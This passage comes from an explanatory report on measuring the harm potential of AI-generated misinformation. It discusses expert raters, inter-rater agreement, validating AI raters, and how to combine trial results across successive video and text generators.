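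This method's strength is that it considers the audience and circumstances as well as the content. A content filter would treat two pictures of a burning tower alike, but these raters would ask who saw each picture and what those viewers could do about it. The method's weakness is that the 41.1% counts judgements of potential harm, not measured damage. The figure also can't be used to estimate the share of all AI-made misinformation that is dangerous, because the items were not a random sample, as Full Fact acknowledges.

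#### Can the ratings compare modalities?

The items include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, so anyone with the full data could calculate the share of harmful items in each format. Those shares would not show how much weight each modality should get, because the formats carry different claims and a chatbot's wrong answer differs from a hoaxer's post. Fact-checkers can also recognise an AI-made video more easily than an AI-written rumour, so the most relevant text is probably missing from the data.

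The sample is also small. Even if half of the items were videos, the shares of videos and other items with harmful potential would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It makes more sense for a trial to measure what share of people believe a claim in each format, and for experts to estimate what those believers might do and how bad it would be. If the experts instead judged matched versions of the same claim, they would have to guess how many people would believe each version, which is what the trial measures.

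#### Validating the experts

A useful rating should not depend much on who gives it. Fact-checkers from Full Fact, AFP and Africa Check tried the same model on 100 claims in 2024. CAMRI, a research institute at the University of Westminster, reports in *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* that independent reviewers found that applying the model consistently across people and organisations was a challenge.

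Raw agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. If two raters each see harmful potential in 41% of items, they will agree on 52% of items by chance (0.41² + 0.59²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If the raters agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so their forecasts also need to be compared with events. The reviewers of the 2024 trial recommended keeping a record of every claim, including those rated harmless, and Cunliffe-Jones has called for independent comparisons with real outcomes. Such comparisons will be difficult, because riots have many causes and because a fact-check prompted by a high rating may prevent the harm raters predicted. A quicker test is to have experts predict the results of a modality trial before anyone sees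 them.

### AI raters

AI raters are cheap enough to judge thousands of fakes. Shen and colleagues built T-Lens, which uses human responses to 8,925 posts to predict whether people will believe and share a post. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a panel of simulated people that rated more AI-generated misinformation than the human experiment could cover. For comparison, the panel also rated 778 claims that fact-checkers had examined. The researchers caution that a difference in average ratings between the two sets does not show that the simulated people can tell which set an individual claim came from.

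To validate an AI rater, evaluators should check whether it predicts the gap between formats in a human trial, using claims and generators that are new to it. An AI rater can correlate highly with human ratings and still miss this gap. Suppose people rate three claims at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 as text and at 30, 60 and 90 as video, while an AI rater gives them 25, 55 and 85 in both formats. The correlation is 0.98 because the AI rater distinguishes more plausible claims from less plausible ones, but it detects none of the 10-point increase from text to video.

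Evaluators would need to repeat the check as generators improve. An AI rater that has learned to mark down clips with distorted hands, for example, might rate every clip as real if it comes from a generator that draws hands correctly. Until an AI rater passes such tests, it is better suited to choosing which fakes to show people than to replacing those people as raters.

### Updating the results for each new model

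AI models change faster than researchers can run trials. The study by Velez and colleagues took more than three months from the first enrolment to the last survey. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends fixing the model version during a trial and stating exactly which people, tasks and systems the result covers. A weight measured for one video generator in 2026 should be reported with the generator and year, and should not be applied to all video.

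Each new trial should include some clips and texts from earlier ones. If viewers believe the old clips as often as before but find the new model's clips more convincing, the model has improved. If they believe the old clips less often, the audience has become more suspicious. To help choose their videos, Xue and colleagues used Rasch modelling, a statistical method that separates an item's difficulty from the ability of the person judging it. The same method could put trials with different audiences on one scale. Evaluators would have to replace the old clips gradually as people come to recognise them.

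Earlier results can also reduce the number of people a new trial needs. Suppose the previous model's video had an advantage in belief of 0.15 SD over text, and evaluators expect a new model to differ from that by about 0.10 SD. A small trial with 250 people per group then gives 0.35 SD, with a standard error of about 0.09. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives a combined estimate of:

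(0.15 ÷ 0.010 + 0.35 ÷ 0.008) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.010 + 1 ÷ 0.008) ≈ 0.26 SD

Combining earlier data with a new trial works only if successive models resemble one another. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, viewers detected about 77% of one recent generator's clips and 25% of another's, so an expected difference of 0.10 SD between models may be far too small. If evaluators allowed for a difference of 0.30 SD instead, the combined estimate would be about 0.33 SD, nearly the same as the new trial's own result, and they would need almost as many participants as without the earlier data.
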